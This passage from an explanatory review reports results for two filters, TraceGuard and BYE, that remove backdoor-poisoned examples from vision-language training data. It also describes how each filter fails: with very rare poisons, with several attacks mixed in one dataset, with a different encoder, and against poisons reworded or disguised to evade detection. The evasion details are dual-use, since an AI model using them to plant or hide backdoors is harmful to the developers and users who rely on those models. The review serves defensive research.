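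This last stage greatly improved the selection on MP-Nav, which initially contained 5% of the poisons and 20% of the clean examples and ended with all the poisons and 4% of the clean examples. The separate rankings also helped. When Li and colleagues averaged the six features into one ranking and deleted the same number of records, five attacks still succeeded 24% to 100% of the time, compared with at most 3.2% with the full method.

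### What the filter caught

Across the 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean examples. It removed at least 90% of the poisons in every attack. The share of clean examples removed ranged from zero for three attacks to 16% for BadMLLM.

Attack success was usually measured as the share of test cases in which the model gave the attacker's result. After training on the filtered data, this measure was at most 1% for 13 attacks and at most 10% for 17. BadCLIP++ succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 89% after random deletion.

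Shadowcast's success rate fell from 97% to 0.2%. Among the filters compared here, that is the best published result against poisons like the meal photo. The model's score on its ordinary task also fell, from 90% to 72%. Deleting all the poisons and nothing else gave a score of 69.5%, so false positives don't explain the drop. The model may have learned something useful from the poisons' text, which was accurate and detailed.

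### When high recall is not enough

TraceGuard caught 91% of the ToxicTextCLIP poisons, yet the attack's success rate went from 93% to 94%. Li and colleagues reran this attack on an image-text matching model with different deletions:

| Records deleted before training | Attack success |
| --- | --- |
| None | 81% |
| The poisons that TraceGuard caught, and no clean examples | 79% |
| Everything that TraceGuard selected | 92% |
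| As many random clean examples as TraceGuard's deletion count | 94% |
| Every poison | 1.6% |

Fewer than one in ten of the poisons remained, but they were enough to sustain the attack. Deleting clean examples may even have strengthened it, perhaps because fewer were left to counteract the poisons. Each row comes from one training run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

That noise can be large. TokenSwap still succeeded 39% of the time after filtering in the main comparison, but only 6% of the time in a later run with the same filter.

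### When poisons are rare

Li and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned examples in four attacks. Against BadCLIP++, TraceGuard caught none of the poisoned examples at any of the four non-zero rates below 5%, although it deleted 10% of the data each time. When 20% of the examples were poisoned, it caught all of them.

This conflicts with the main comparison, where it caught every BadCLIP++ poison even though they made up only about 0.3% of the dataset. The preprint doesn't reconcile the two results. The researchers drew new samples of clean and poisoned records for the rate experiment, so detection may depend heavily on which clean records are present.

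Detection doesn't always get easier when more of the data is poisoned. For Concept-Guided Backdoor, recall fell from 100% to 3% when the poisoned share of the data rose from 10% to 20%.

Fifty poisoned records in a million would be 0.005% of the data, a thousandth of the 5% rate and about a sixtieth of the rate in the main BadCLIP++ run. Attacks can work at very low rates, at least on other kinds of model. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which poisoning 0.01% of the data was enough to backdoor CLIP.

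TraceGuard's own rules could also make it miss poisons at this scale. Its smallest initial selection is 1% of the data, or 10,000 records out of a million. Even if that selection contained all 50 poisons, they would make up only 0.5% of it. A phrase has to cover a fixed share of the selection before TraceGuard uses it, so a slogan in 50 records would probably not qualify. A sharp drop in feature values might still isolate the poisons, but only if they ranked above thousands of unusual but clean records.

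### Clean and mixed datasets

With no poisons present, TraceGuard deleted 5% of CC3M, 10% of COCO's training set and 5% of its validation set. It always deletes something because its rules fall back on an initial selection when there is no clear pattern.

TraceGuard deleted 20% of an equal mixture of these three sources and CIRR, an image-retrieval dataset. It removed 41% of the CC3M examples, compared with 5% when it filtered CC3M alone, but only 6% to 7% of the COCO examples. Visual instruction datasets such as *FineVision* are usually mixtures, so a developer who filters one in a single pass could lose much of one clean source without stopping any attack. Filtering each source separately might avoid this, but a group of poisons spread over several sources would then be smaller in each.

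TraceGuard can also miss poisons when a dataset contains several attacks, because it deletes only one final set. Li and colleagues put 600 poisons from several attacks into a dataset of 100,000 records. With Patch Backdoor and BadCLIP++ in equal numbers, the filter caught all the BadCLIP++ poisons but only 5% of the Patch Backdoor poisons. With two more attacks in the mixture, it caught at least 90% of the poisons from Patch Backdoor and the two added attacks, but less than 1% of the BadCLIP++ poisons.

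### Attackers who know the filter, and other encoders

Some evidence suggests that hiding poisoned examples weakens an attack. Li and colleagues altered poisoned pictures so that their neighbourhoods looked more normal. Even with no filter, this cut the success rate of BadCLIP++ from 87% to 9% and of MP-Nav from 94% to 4%.

Text-Guided Backdoor was an exception. Using two wordings across its poisoned examples cut TraceGuard's recall without weakening the attack. It also raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5% on average, though results varied widely between training runs.

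Changing the filter's encoder did more damage, and not only on Shadowcast and MP-Nav. Averaging the results for all 19 attacks gives:

| Encoder in the filter | Average recall | Average false positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (default) | 98% | 5% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 72% | 6% |
| CLIP RN50 | 67% | 5% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 63% | 13% |
| SigLIP Base | 28% | 9% |

Recall for VL-Trojan, TrojVLM and CorruptEncoder was 100% with every encoder. For BadCLIP++, it was 100% with RN50 and 1% with ViT-B/16, while for C² Attack it was 0% with RN50 and almost 100% with ViT-B/16.

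If the theory explained most of TraceGuard's success, a comparable encoder should have worked nearly as well. A drop this large suggests that the fixed settings suit the default encoder particularly well, and the same may be true for these 19 attacks. All the results come from the team that built the filter, which plans to release its code when the paper is accepted. Until then, anyone checking the results would have to rebuild the method from its description.

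Running time is less of an obstacle. The largest dataset, with about 592,000 records, took a little over three to four hours, not counting training. If running time grew in proportion to the number of records, 24 million records would take about a week on the same hardware.

### Training first, then looking for traces

TraceGuard has to estimate from a public encoder how the data will affect a model. Another approach is to train the model on the suspect data and examine the effects. *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a filter called BYE.

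BYE uses attention, the set of weights that determines how much each part of the picture contributes when the model begins its answer. LLaVA-1.5 divides a picture into 576 parts. On a clean picture, the weights spread over the relevant objects. On a picture with a backdoor trigger, the fine-tuned model concentrates them on the trigger. BYE measures this spread in each layer with the entropy

H = −Σₜ aₜ log aₜ

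where aₜ is the weight on part t and the weights add up to 1. If the model spread its attention evenly over all 576 parts, H would be about 6.4. If it put 90% on one part and spread the rest evenly, H would be about 1.0.

The method keeps only the layers where the entropies form two well-separated groups, averages each record's entropies across those layers, and deletes the records in the low-entropy group. The developer then fine-tunes a fresh copy of the model on the remaining records.

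Rong and colleagues put a small black square at the centre of 10% of the training pictures and paired them with a fixed answer such as "Backdoor Attack!". On four datasets and two VLMs, BYE caught 80% to almost 100% of these poisons and made few errors. On ScienceQA, a set of 6,218 school science questions, the figures for LLaVA-1.5 work out to about 589 of 622 poisons caught and 7 clean examples wrongly removed. The attack's success rate on LLaVA-1.5 fell from at least 83% to at most 1.4%.

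For InternVL2.5, the other VLM, the backdoor's success rate fell to between 7% and 12%. On a set of questions about satellite images, BYE caught 99.8% of the poisoned examples aimed at this model, but the backdoor still worked 7% of the time.

This approach doesn't depend on a stand-in encoder, but the developer has to train the model twice. Rong and colleagues fine-tuned on no more than 10,000 examples at a time, using small add-on matrices and four graphics cards, so a second run was practical. A collection of millions would require another full training run, plus a pass over every record to collect the attention weights. The trial model also contains the backdoor, so the developer has to keep it out of use.

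BYE also depends on the poison leaving a trace in the model's attention. *TCAP* (2026), which presents a rival filter, reports that BYE fails against triggers spread across the whole picture, because attention has no single spot to concentrate on. It also reports that BYE does worse on newer VLMs and doesn't extend to triggers outside the picture. The perturbation in the meal photo covers the whole picture and isn't a trigger, so BYE would probably miss it. Li and colleagues didn't include BYE in their comparison, so the two filters haven't been measured on the same poisons.

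Rare poisons are a problem here too. BYE needs a low-entropy group large enough to show up as a separate cluster, and its main tests used a 10% poisoning rate. With 50 poisons in a million records, BYE might split the clean records into two groups and delete one, or find no suitable layer. Its results are already sensitive to how far apart it requires the groups to be. Without this requirement, about half of the records BYE deleted from ScienceQA were clean, and when Rong and colleagues made the requirement 50% stricter, no layer qualified.

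Training loss from a trial run can also help identify poisoned records. Huang and colleagues describe Anti-Backdoor Learning, an older method for image classifiers that flags the records with the lowest loss, since a model tends to learn a repeated trigger quickly. The loss filter that Wu and colleagues tried on mislabelled pictures instead removed the records with the highest loss. A developer who doesn't know which attack to expect therefore can't tell whether to delete the records with the lowest loss or the highest.
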